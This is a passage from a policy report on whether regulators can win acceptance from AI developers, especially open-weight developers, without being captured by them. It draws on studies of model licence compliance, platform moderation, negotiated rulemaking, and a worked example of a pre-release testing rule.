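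Punishment also comes too late to undo the release of a model's weights. A regulator can order a company to shut down an online service, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, and those people can remove many of the model's safeguards.

The large number of developers also weakens procedural justice, which works mainly through contact with an authority. Among environmental managers, views about legitimacy seemed to matter most when a company dealt directly with a regulator, and a hobbyist may never deal with one. A consultation as large as the one on the European code, which had nearly 1,000 participants, could include only one in 18,000 of Hugging Face's users, and the rest would have to trust that someone like them had spoken.

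There are few hosting sites, so a regulator can deter them much more easily than it can deter their users. But the authority an open-source developer then deals with is a private company, either the host that sets the site's rules or the firm that wrote a model's licence.

### Responsible-AI licences

A responsible-AI licence lets people use and modify a model but forbids certain uses, such as harassment, disinformation and malware. Researchers proposed such licences in 2018. By the end of 2023, about 40,000 software and model repositories had one, according to *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024). These repositories include BLOOM, a language model from the BigScience research collaboration, and the image generator Stable Diffusion. Meta and Google put similar restrictions on their Llama and Gemma models.

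McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use*, examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. Of the licensed models, 12.1 per cent had restrictions on use and 61.5 per cent had an ordinary open-source licence. In earlier work, they found that more than 20 per cent had restrictions. The share may have fallen even as the number of such models grew, or the two studies may have counted differently.

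These figures show what publishers ask of other people, but not how many users obey, and McDuff and colleagues say tools for finding out are severely lacking. A scanner can detect that a program contains a certain model, but not that someone is using the program to harass an ex-partner. Adoption may also overstate how many publishers support the restrictions, since people who adapt Llama are supposed to pass on Meta's terms whether or not they like them.

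These terms may have little binding force. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, studied the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face and found that only 106 referred to an acceptable use policy. They note that American courts have generally been reluctant to enforce linked terms that a user never clearly accepted. Alibaba, for example, publishes a usage policy for its Qwen models, but the models' own pages do not mention it, so a developer could break the policy without ever having seen it.

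### How the terms disappear

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, followed licences from datasets to the models trained on them, and from models to applications. They collected records of 364,917 datasets and 1,627,519 models. On GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, they found 136,375 repositories that used the more popular models. They counted a violation when the later licence conflicted with the earlier one.

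| Step | Links checked | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset to model | 79,667 | 17.5% |
| Model to application | 362,424 | 35.5% |
| Dataset to application | 204,307 | 25.0% |

In most violations between models and applications (84.9 per cent), developers released the application under a permissive licence that left out the model's restrictions. Suppose a model's licence bans harassment and requires anyone who passes the model on to include the ban. A programmer builds a chat application with the model and publishes everything under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. A company that finds the application sees only the MIT licence and never learns of the ban. Only 0.4 per cent of applications that used models with AI-specific licences kept a licence of that kind.

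The violation rate depends heavily on the test. Under the compatibility rules of a European Commission licensing tool, only 3.2 per cent of the links between models and applications were violations, but Jewitt and colleagues argue that those rules miss the special terms in AI licences. Their own figure may be too high, because a program that merely downloads a model when it runs may not be distributing the model, and so may not have to pass on the terms. A developer who drops a licence's ban on harassment has also not necessarily harassed anyone.

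Developers who adapt models do better on this measure than those who build applications. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) compared 320,065 adapted models with their originals and found that only 15 per cent had a different licence. Licences that changed usually became more permissive, which Laufer and colleagues take as a sign that pressure towards openness outweighs fear of legal enforcement. The other 85 per cent are weak evidence of obedience, since most licences on the site were already permissive and keeping one requires no sacrifice.

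### Ignorance, inconvenience or refusal?

Developers may drop a safety term because they don't know about it, don't bother to keep it, or reject it. Fair procedure mainly helps when they reject it.

| Cause | Likely response to a warning | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Fixes the problem | Clear terms that developers see before they download |
| Inconvenience | Agrees but puts it off | Templates and automatic checks |
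| Refusal | Disputes the rule or keeps breaking it | A say in the rule, or a different rule |

In the closest thing to a test, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) reported 60 licence conflicts to the projects responsible (*Hidden Licensing Risks in the LLMware Ecosystem*). Developers confirmed 11 of them and fixed eight, denied nine, and had not answered the other 40. The eight fixes suggest that those developers hadn't known about the conflicts, because a warning was enough. The denials could be refusals, but they could also be correct, since the software that found the conflicts makes mistakes. Inconvenience best explains the silence, although refusal could explain it too. The researchers chose active, widely used projects and conflicts that a developer could fix by changing or clarifying a licence, so developers in a random sample would probably have responded less.

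Other evidence also suggests that many developers do not understand the terms. Questions about what a licence meant made up 21.1 per cent of the language-model licence discussions that Wang and colleagues examined, but only 3.6 per cent of licence discussions about ordinary open-source software. *DevLicOps* (2025) cites a survey of 574 developers in which only 11.9 per cent had any formal training in copyright law or the legal implications of AI code generators.

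The best evidence that inconvenience explains non-compliance comes from licences that hardly anyone objects to. MIT and similar licences ask people to include the licence text and a copyright notice when they share the work. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) found both in 74.2 per cent of 16,408 GitHub applications carrying such licences, but in only 3.2 per cent of 4,077 Hugging Face models. Large organisations did no better. Only seven of 462 models and datasets from 15 leading publishers included both. Principled refusal seems an unlikely explanation, because the publishers had chosen these licences themselves.

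Jewitt and colleagues point to the design of the sites. GitHub developers expect to see a licence file, while Hugging Face asks for a label on the model's page. If design is the reason, a regulator might improve compliance more by getting Hugging Face to change a form than by holding a hearing. But design can't be the whole explanation, because only 5.75 per cent of the GitHub applications linked to models with complete notices kept those notices. Developers apparently take more care over their own licences than over other people's.

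Safety documentation shows a similar mixture of effort and neglect. Of the 500 popular models that Chae and colleagues studied, 498 had a model card and 376 included information related to safety. The amount of safety information depended on who had published the model and almost not at all on how many people downloaded it. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face* (2026) scored the documentation in 97,940 records and found an average of 54 out of 100. Laufer and colleagues found that cards for adapted models are on average about half as long as the originals', and that about 30 per cent of adapted models have cards that mention automatic generation. These cards could be symbolic compliance, but a volunteer with little time might use a template because it makes the documentation easier to complete.

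### Rules on hosting platforms

*Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) recounts that Hugging Face initially had no public terms of service. Its first terms, in 2021, contained little about moderation. The company wrote more detailed rules after a controversy over GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an offensive message board.

Developers have had reason to doubt that Hugging Face applies its rules consistently. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden*, the company removed models that imitated Xi Jinping's voice but kept similar ones of Joe Biden. Hugging Face relies heavily on users' reports, so it may have received a complaint only about the Xi models, though the removals may look like political favouritism. A published reason for each removal would help developers tell favouritism from a difference in complaints.

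Some hosts also make people apply for access before downloading a model, which is one of the few moments when a developer must deal with an authority. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) counted 85 user comments about getting access to models on Hugging Face and only five about licence terms. The sample is small, but it suggests people think more about getting the file than about its licence terms.

#### When users organised against a rule

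The clearest case of refusal began in May 2025, when Civitai, a site for image-generation models, banned models that depict real people. People had used such models to make pornography of women without their consent. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that Civitai cited pressure from payment processors and new laws. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that users then organised on the chat service Discord to save the models, and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

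Civitai had given uploaders short notice before removing their models. Advance notice is normally part of a fair procedure, but here it also gave users time to make copies. The users may have objected to how Civitai made the decision, or they may just have wanted the models. Hugging Face's rules prohibit sexual content of real people without their consent, but *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) notes that enforcement depends on reports and large-scale moderation.

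A small number of people did most of the copying. *Monet* (2026) traced 3,820 copied files from an archive of image models to 942 Hugging Face repositories, which belonged to only 424 accounts. Uploading to Civitai had been similarly uneven. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that one user had posted 975 models of real people, while almost half of the uploaders had posted just one.

This concentration limits what legitimacy can achieve. Roads are much safer when 95 per cent of drivers obey the speed limit than when nobody does, but if 999 of the 1,000 people holding a dangerous model delete it, the last one can upload it again for everybody. Wide acceptance of a rule would still mean fewer new dangerous models and more reports to moderators, so it is worth having before a release, though it does much less afterwards.

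Hosts can at least make banned models harder to find. Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reports that Hugging Face removed some or all of the content posted by users whom the site had identified earlier, although most of those users still seemed to have accounts. How much a host removes depends on its users' attitudes and on its motives, including protecting its reputation and meeting its payment processors' demands.

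### The objections, and the replies

Open-source developers often object that safety rules are vague. BigScience's licence, for example, forbids using a model to "defame, disparage or otherwise harass others". Read literally, this would stop a satirist from using the model to disparage a politician, and perhaps a programmer from using it to generate insults to train an abuse filter. McDuff and colleagues reply that licences should use standard wording, with special terms for fields such as medicine. Standard wording would reduce confusion, but a precise ban is easier to get around.

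Another objection is that larger rivals write the rules. Meta and Google drafted the terms for their own models, and Chae and colleagues cite the criticism that private companies are setting norms for everyone else. This objection is weaker against safety laws, which put the heaviest duties on the largest developers or the most capable models.

BigScience's licence could be used to test whether developers comply more when they have a say in the rules. If developers respect rules written by people like them, they should keep this licence more often than Meta's or Google's when they adapt the models. The available data could show whether they do, but Jewitt and colleagues group all AI-specific licences together. A fair comparison would also have to account for differences in who uses each model.

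The free-software movement holds that people should be free to run a program for any purpose, study it, share it and distribute modified versions. The Open Source Initiative's Open Source Definition likewise forbids licences from discriminating against particular fields of use. A licence that bans some uses contradicts these principles even if its drafters consulted fairly. Developers who hold these principles will probably deny that a licensor has any authority to limit use, so perceived legitimacy is unlikely to make up for the disagreement.

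One reply is that criminal law already limits what people may do with software, so a licence that bans fraud doesn't restrict honest users. Supporters of unrestricted licences can answer that the ban is then unnecessary. A better reply is that a safety rule can apply to the publisher before release and leave users free to study and run the model. If the rule also covered people who adapt models, it would still restrict their freedom to share modified versions.

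Companies have made some of the loudest arguments for openness. In July 2026, Nvidia and other technology companies published an open letter defending open-weight models (SiliconANGLE, *Nvidia, other tech giants caution against open-source AI ban in open letter*, 2026). They warned against "premature restrictions", and OpenAI later signed the letter, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run their own models, so the letter is weak evidence of what unpaid developers would accept.

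### Did concessions bring cooperation?

Open-source organisations have won some concessions from lawmakers. In August 2024 Mozilla, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, raised concerns about SB 1047 in a joint letter. Lawmakers narrowed the bill's duties for open models and for people who adapt them, but the governor vetoed it, so there was no compliance to measure.

In 2023, GitHub, Hugging Face, Creative Commons and others asked EU lawmakers to protect open-source development in the AI Act. The final Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risks. Developers of exempt models must still publish a copyright policy and a summary of the training data.

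*Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) searched Hugging Face for references to the AI Act up to September 2026, a month after fines became possible. Only 1,394 of more than 4.2 million documentation pages (0.033 per cent) contained a relevant mention. Most of these (1,129) were statements about compliance or responsibility, often a sentence or two long, and some said that users were responsible for complying.

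Many of these projects are not general-purpose models, and a developer can publish a training summary without naming the Act, so this does not show that 99.967 per cent of projects broke the law. The study also does not show whether the exemption changed anyone's behaviour. To find out, researchers would need to compare what share of exempt and non-exempt developers publish the two documents required of both groups.

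There was little open defiance either. Only nine pages claimed that the Act, or part of it, did not apply. One treated a computing threshold from the European Commission's non-binding guidelines as part of the law, which looks more like confusion than protest. Users did little to enforce the Act themselves. They alleged violations in 15 discussions, but one person started ten of these, and others reported that person as a spammer in three.

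The exemption may even discourage developers from adding safety terms to their licences. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues note that a model qualifies only if people can use it without restrictions. A developer who adopts a responsible-AI licence could therefore face more paperwork than one who places no limits on use.

### Coordinated disclosure

Open-source developers follow some restrictive norms of their own. Under coordinated disclosure, a person who finds a security flaw tells the software's maintainers privately and gives them time to fix it, often 90 days, before publishing the details. Security researchers developed the practice after years of argument about whether to publish flaws immediately, and the law usually doesn't require them to wait.

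Maintainers mostly fix the flaws reported to them. Project Zero, a security team at Google, reported 376 flaws under a 90-day deadline between 2019 and 2021, and developers had fixed 351 of them by early 2022. The developers of Linux, the open-source operating system, took 25 days on average, less than Apple, Microsoft or Google. Legitimacy may be part of the reason, but the deadline is also a threat, since maintainers who do nothing will face embarrassment and attacks. There is no comparable count of researchers who publish flaws without giving maintainers time to fix them.

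The norm is also less demanding than most AI safety rules would be. The researcher waits for a fixed period, then publishes and gets the credit. The maintainers get time to prepare a repair but can't block publication. Both can see why they should wait, because a repair will protect users. Once a model's weights are public, no repair can reach every copy, so a similar norm for open models would have to put the waiting period before the release.

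## Can regulators earn developers' acceptance without being captured by them?

Regulators can probably win some acceptance from developers by explaining rules, hearing objections and allowing appeals, without weakening the rules. But developers also accept a rule more readily when it suits them, so an agency that wants their approval has a reason to give way. Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the industry it oversees, can happen without bribery or bad faith.

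### Reasons, hearings and appeals

Lind and Arndt-Bascle, in The Regulatory Review, list explanation as one element of a fair procedure. In a survey experiment and a case study, Esaiasson and other political scientists found that listening to citizens and explaining a policy increased acceptance more than following majority opinion did. A regulator may therefore gain more acceptance by listening to developers and explaining a strict rule than by changing it. However, people who disliked the policy found it hard to believe that politicians had listened, and a developer facing an expensive rule would be in the same position.

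The reasons regulators give may not have to be good ones. *Voice, Control, and Belonging* (MacCoun, 2005) cites research in which members of disadvantaged groups readily accepted empty explanations for their situation, though an AI company's lawyers would be harder to satisfy.

A hearing can also make a decision seem fairer even when it doesn't change the decision. MacCoun describes an experiment in which Allan Lind and two colleagues gave students a demanding work schedule. One group had no chance to comment. Another commented on a tentative schedule, and the experimenter then made it easier. The experimenter told a third group that the schedule was final, invited their comments anyway, and then kept it unchanged. The students whose comments led to a change thought the procedure fairest, but those in the third group still thought it fairer than the students with no say did. They also felt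 they had more control than those students, although they had no control over the schedule.

This fits the argument in *Revisiting the Instrumentality of Voice* (Hildreth, Moore and Blader, 2014) that having a voice makes people think they will get what they want. If so, a developer's goodwill may not last. The students took part in one experiment, but a frontier developer deals with the same regulator for years and can count how often its comments made a difference.

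The best evidence involving appeals comes from arbitration in American federal courts, where litigants could accept the arbitrator's award or reject it and go to trial. MacCoun reports a study across nine states in which litigants' decisions to accept were more closely associated with how fair they thought the hearing was (a standardised coefficient of 0.47) than with the size of the award (0.20). A developer that respects a regulator's procedure might likewise accept a ruling it could appeal. But every litigant had the right to a trial, so the study cannot show whether that right made anyone more willing to accept the award.

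Accepting a decision is also different from complying with the law. In a survey of Californians by Tyler and Yuen Huo, fair treatment had a coefficient of 0.32 for accepting an authority's decision, but only 0.06 for compliance. Tyler and Huo attribute this to fear of punishment, which can make people comply without acceptance. A regulator that made its procedures fairer might therefore have friendlier meetings with developers but see little change in what they do.

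### Rules negotiated with industry

American agencies have tried giving companies a much larger role in writing rules. In negotiated rulemaking, an agency forms a committee of companies, trade associations, citizen groups and its own staff, which tries to agree on a draft rule. If the committee agrees, the agency usually proposes that draft and invites public comment, as it would for any rule. Supporters expected this to save time and prevent lawsuits, since people who had agreed to a rule would have little reason to challenge it.

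Coglianese (1997), in *Assessing Consensus*, checked court records and found challenges to at least six of the 12 rules that the EPA had completed through negotiation. The challenge rate for all EPA rules issued between 1987 and 1991 was 26 per cent. Companies or other groups had challenged 35 per cent of significant rules under two major environmental laws, which is a fairer comparison because the agency didn't negotiate trivial rules.

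Twelve rules are too few to show that negotiation causes lawsuits. If the true rate for negotiated rules were 35 per cent, chance would produce six or more challenges about one time in five. But if negotiation had cut the rate to 20 per cent, as a government review had claimed, six or more would occur only about one time in 50. Coglianese also points out that officials chose which rules to negotiate and presumably picked ones where agreement seemed possible, which should have made negotiation look better.

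Some challengers had not taken part in the negotiations. Three chemical trade associations, for example, sued over a list of chemicals that furniture makers, coating suppliers and environmental groups had agreed on. But an asbestos industry group signed a consensus statement on asbestos in schools and then sued. Philip Harter, the lawyer who did most to develop negotiated rulemaking, replied that none of the challenged rules matched what the committee had agreed, and that Coglianese had miscounted how long the negotiations took. In *Assessing the Advocacy of Negotiated Rulemaking* (2001), Coglianese answered that these criticisms lacked support.

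A more important objection is that lawsuits are a poor measure of acceptance. Companies often sue before a legal deadline to keep their options open, then settle. A water suppliers' association sued over one of the six rules for this reason and withdrew its case within months. Coglianese accepts that a lawsuit does not make a rule a failure, and that negotiation might have other benefits, such as better information or compliance.

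*Regulatory Negotiation and the Legitimacy Benefit* (Freeman and Langbein, 2000) draws on interviews that Langbein and Neil Kerwin conducted with more than 100 participants in eight negotiated EPA rules, and with participants in six ordinary rules on similar subjects. The interviewers asked both groups the same questions. People who had negotiated reported more learning and more satisfaction. They were also more likely to find the rule acceptable, which is what Freeman and Langbein mean by legitimacy.

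That is a weaker meaning than Tyler's, because a company can find a rule acceptable without believing that the agency was entitled to impose it. Participants were more satisfied mostly because they thought they had got a better rule. They may also have wanted to believe that the months they spent on it were worthwhile. Freeman and Langbein reply that people put effort into ordinary rulemaking too, and that the benefit is real whatever its psychological cause. But neither they nor Coglianese measured the main outcome, whether companies that negotiated a rule were more likely to obey it.

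### The capture argument

The argument that seeking developers' approval leads to capture has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Developers judge a regulator's fairness partly by whether they get what they want.
2. They hold most of the expertise, so the regulator depends on them to know what a rule would cost and achieve.
3. Nobody else puts as much pressure on the regulator.
4. A regulator that seeks developers' approval will therefore drift towards weak rules.

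#### Do developers judge fairness by results?

The first premise is well supported, at least for people. In the two experiments reported in *Legitimacy from Decision-Making Influence and Outcome Favourability*, respondents found a decision much more acceptable when it went their way. Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016), in *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, argue that a favourable outcome is the dominant reason people accept policies and that governments can achieve little by improving procedure. For each extra point the EPA negotiators gave a rule, on an 11-point scale, for benefiting their own organisation, their rating of the whole process was 0.3 higher. An agency that treated this rating as a target could probably raise it by making concessions.

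Defenders of procedural justice reply that procedure matters more than outcome even when stakes are large. MacCoun cites a study of high-stakes arbitration in which litigants judged fairness in much the same way as people in small cases. But people can use the same criteria to judge fairness in large and small cases and still care more about the money in the large ones. MacCoun also cites a review of 45 studies in which procedure typically had more influence when people did badly, but people can do badly with little at stake, as when they lose an appeal against a parking ticket.

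Two other findings suggest that outcomes may matter more to AI developers than to the average litigant. Professionals who represented taxpayers in audits gave the result more weight than the taxpayers did, and frontier developers also send professionals to meet their regulators. People also pay less attention to procedure when they have a strong moral conviction about the right result, as some open-source developers do about the freedom to share software. None of this research covers a company deciding whether to give up hundreds of millions of dollars, so the claim about large stakes is unproven for the AI decisions where it matters most.

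#### Who has the expertise?

The second premise is partly right. In 70 per cent of their answers in Kerwin and Langbein's interviews, businesses said they had all the information they needed, while no environmental group said so. The most common explanation for missing information, at 31 per cent, was that somebody had it and did not share it. AI developers have a similar advantage, because they run experiments on models that nobody outside the company can use.

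A regulator can reduce this advantage by hiring engineers, demanding test records and giving outside evaluators access to models. It can also separate technical questions from political ones. A developer may know best how often its model gives dangerous advice about viruses, but how much danger the public should accept is a political question. Unver argues in *From Technocracy to Democracy* that the European Union's AI Act blurs this distinction by leaving much of the detail to standards bodies, where industry and technical experts usually dominate. A company that meets the resulting standards is legally presumed to have met the corresponding requirements for high-risk systems.

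#### Does anyone push back?

The third premise is often true too. In *Revisiting the Impact of Judicial Review on Agency Rulemakings*, Wagner examined 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution and found that officials and industry had worked out most of them with no input from anyone else. Courts reviewed only 8 per cent of the rules. Public-interest groups won nearly all the cases they brought, but the EPA mostly limited or ignored the rulings and did not issue new versions of the rules.

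Wagner suggests that the right to sue may make capture worse. If only industry can afford a long case, officials have more reason to avoid annoying industry than to avoid annoying anyone else. The right to appeal is part of a fair procedure, but it can also give a rich company leverage over officials before the company files anything.

Freeman and Langbein found no sign that negotiation increased capture. Participants thought the EPA was about as responsive to outside groups in negotiated rulemaking as in ordinary rulemaking, and that the EPA itself and big business had the most influence in both. This is some evidence against the idea that seeking agreement weakens rules. Capture seems to depend more on whose approval an agency seeks than on whether it seeks approval. However, the evidence relies on participants' impressions, and doing no worse than ordinary rulemaking is a low standard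 if industry already dominates it.

### Hearing from more people

A regulator can reduce that imbalance by also listening to the public, independent scientists and smaller developers, but inviting them is not enough. Environmental groups in the EPA negotiations reported spending half of their resources on a single rule, compared with an average of 26 per cent for all participants. Even so, 41 per cent of their representatives thought they had little or no influence, compared with 8 per cent of those from general business. The disparity was the same in ordinary rulemaking.

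Funding some participants, as the EPA did, would help. An AI regulator could pay for a university laboratory to repeat a developer's experiment or for a start-up to send an engineer to a hearing. Developers could accuse the regulator of funding its own supporters, but that accusation would be harder to sustain if the regulator published the selection criteria and an independent body made the grants.

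When an agency publishes its reasons, outsiders can check its decision. Suppose it cuts a testing period from three weeks to one. If it publishes the experiment that persuaded it, a rival scientist can look for mistakes, but if it says only that it acted "after consultation", outsiders can't tell whether it had good grounds. Courts can also examine published reasons. Wagner cites an estimate that nearly 40 per cent of the American regulations that courts struck down failed because the agency had not properly explained or documented its reasoning.

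Consulting more people does not guarantee that developers will accept the result. Meta, for example, refused to sign the European code of practice despite wide consultation on it. An agency that consults more people will disappoint more of them, and some developers will trust it less because it listened to their critics.

### Fair procedure and bad decisions

Even a regulator that everyone considers fair can make bad decisions. MacCoun calls procedural fairness a double-edged sword because people's wish for a voice and for respect helps them cooperate but also leaves them open to manipulation. In one case he recounts, lawyers had agreed on a settlement, but the plaintiff wanted her day in court. The judge put on a robe, led her into an empty courtroom and let her tell her story from the witness chair. She then accepted the settlement, which may have been a good one, though the staged hearing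 gave her no way to tell.

The public is easier to manipulate with a process that only looks fair than developers are. A regulator could agree on a weak rule with five companies, then hold televised hearings where anyone may speak but no one can change the rule. Developers would accept the rule because they would have to do little to comply, and voters might accept it because the hearings looked fair. A survey of both groups' satisfaction would not reveal that the rule was weak.

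Zalnieriute argues in *Against Procedural Fetishism in the Automated State* that much of AI governance, including audits, impact assessments and bodies such as Facebook's Oversight Board, makes companies look accountable and distracts people from asking how much power those companies should have. Zalnieriute accepts that procedures can make automated decisions more accurate and consistent, but also wants binding limits on companies. The criticism applies to a safety regulator that can order better paperwork but cannot stop a release.

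MacCoun proposes comparing what people believe about a procedure with what it does. A regulator could publish every substantial comment on a draft rule and say whether it led to a change. If 80 per cent of citizens believed that the hearings had influenced the rule, but none of their comments had changed it, their trust would be misplaced.

### One testing rule, designed twice

Suppose a regulator wants outsiders to test every frontier model before its release for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Five companies together release 20 frontier models a year. The regulator's first draft of the rule requires a three-week test by an evaluator the regulator assigns.

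In the first design, the regulator seeks only developers' approval. It meets the five companies in private, asks each to score the draft out of ten, and keeps revising until the average reaches eight. The companies ask for a shorter test, then for the right to choose the evaluator, then for the final decision on release. Each request sounds reasonable, and granting it raises the score.

In the second design, the regulator publishes the draft with its evidence and gives anyone 60 days to comment. It answers the main objections in writing. It also says that the three-week test will take effect on a fixed date if there is no agreement, so the companies gain nothing by stalling. *In Memory of Phil Harter* (2023) describes the tactic of stating what will happen without agreement in negotiated rulemaking. Developers argue that one week is enough, but a university laboratory shows that short tests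 miss too much, and the regulator keeps the three weeks.

| | For developers' approval alone | With an open procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Test | One week, by an evaluator the developer picks | Three weeks, by an evaluator the regulator assigns |
| Reasons | Private | Public, except for dangerous details and trade secrets |
| Deadline for a decision | Whenever the developer wants to release | Five working days after the test |
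| Appeal | A call to the head of the agency | An independent panel, while the model stays unreleased |
| Penalties | A letter of concern | A warning for late forms, rising to a fine and suspension for an untested release |
| Main risk | Full compliance with a test that misses most dangerous models | Delay, lawsuits and misplaced trust in an elaborate process |

The first design could easily produce better compliance figures and still catch fewer dangerous models. Suppose two of the 20 models are dangerous, and that a one-week test catches 30 per cent of dangerous models while a three-week test catches 80 per cent. If every company complies with the one-week test, it will catch 0.6 dangerous models a year on average. If companies submit only three-quarters of their dangerous models for the three-week test, it will still catch 1.2. The longer test does better as long as companies submit more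 than 37.5 per cent of the dangerous models. It could do worse if the companies with the most dangerous models were also the most likely to evade it. Both dangerous models could then go untested even with 90 per cent compliance.

The strict rule also costs more. If a three-week delay costs $10 million in lost sales per model, as it did for the developer at the beginning of this report, testing 20 models a year would cost $200 million, compared with about $67 million for the one-week test. Most of the $200 million would come from delaying harmless models. Developers are entitled to object to this, and a regulator that dismissed every such objection as attempted capture would make worse rules.

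Penalties should be easier to set than in the earlier example, because a company cannot secretly release a product to the public. If the regulator had a four-in-five chance of collecting the fine, a fine above $12.5 million would outweigh the $10 million gain. The regulator could start with warnings for minor breaches, as in the enforcement pyramid, and reserve this fine for companies that skip the test.

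The open procedure also has weaknesses. The regulator has to decide what happens if it misses its five-day deadline. If the developer may then release the model, models can be released without approval whenever the regulator lacks the staff to decide in time. If the developer must keep waiting, the deadline doesn't protect it from delay. A compromise would be to send overdue cases straight to the appeal panel.

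The right of appeal can also bias officials toward approval. If only developers can appeal, officials will learn that blocking a model leads to months of work, while approving one does not. Letting the evaluator or an independent scientist appeal against approvals would correct this, but rivals could then use friendly experts to delay each other. The panel could reject weak appeals quickly, but no version of the rule gives developers certainty, outsiders a real say and everyone a fast decision.

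### Legitimacy as a continuing exchange

The regulator would also have to revise the rule as models change. Bottoms and Tankebe describe a dialogue in which an authority may adjust its claim to legitimacy after hearing its audience's response, and the exchange then begins again. A survey of developers on the day the rule took effect would record their views at only one point in this exchange.

Suppose that after a year the three-week test has found nothing wrong with any model below a certain size, and developers ask for an exemption for those models. Granting it could be a sensible response to evidence or the first step towards capture, and the exemption alone wouldn't show which. The two cases differ in whether the regulator would have granted the same request to a critic with equally good evidence, and whether it would tighten the rule again if a small model turned out to be dangerous.

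Bottoms and Tankebe also stress that people in power need confidence in their own right to use it. Officials at a new AI agency who doubt that they understand the technology may look to developers for reassurance and treat each complaint as proof that the agency has gone too far. An agency with its own engineers and a clear mandate from the legislature can tolerate being unpopular for a while. It can also admit a mistake without giving up its right to decide, which is hard for officials who think their authority depends on the companies' approval.
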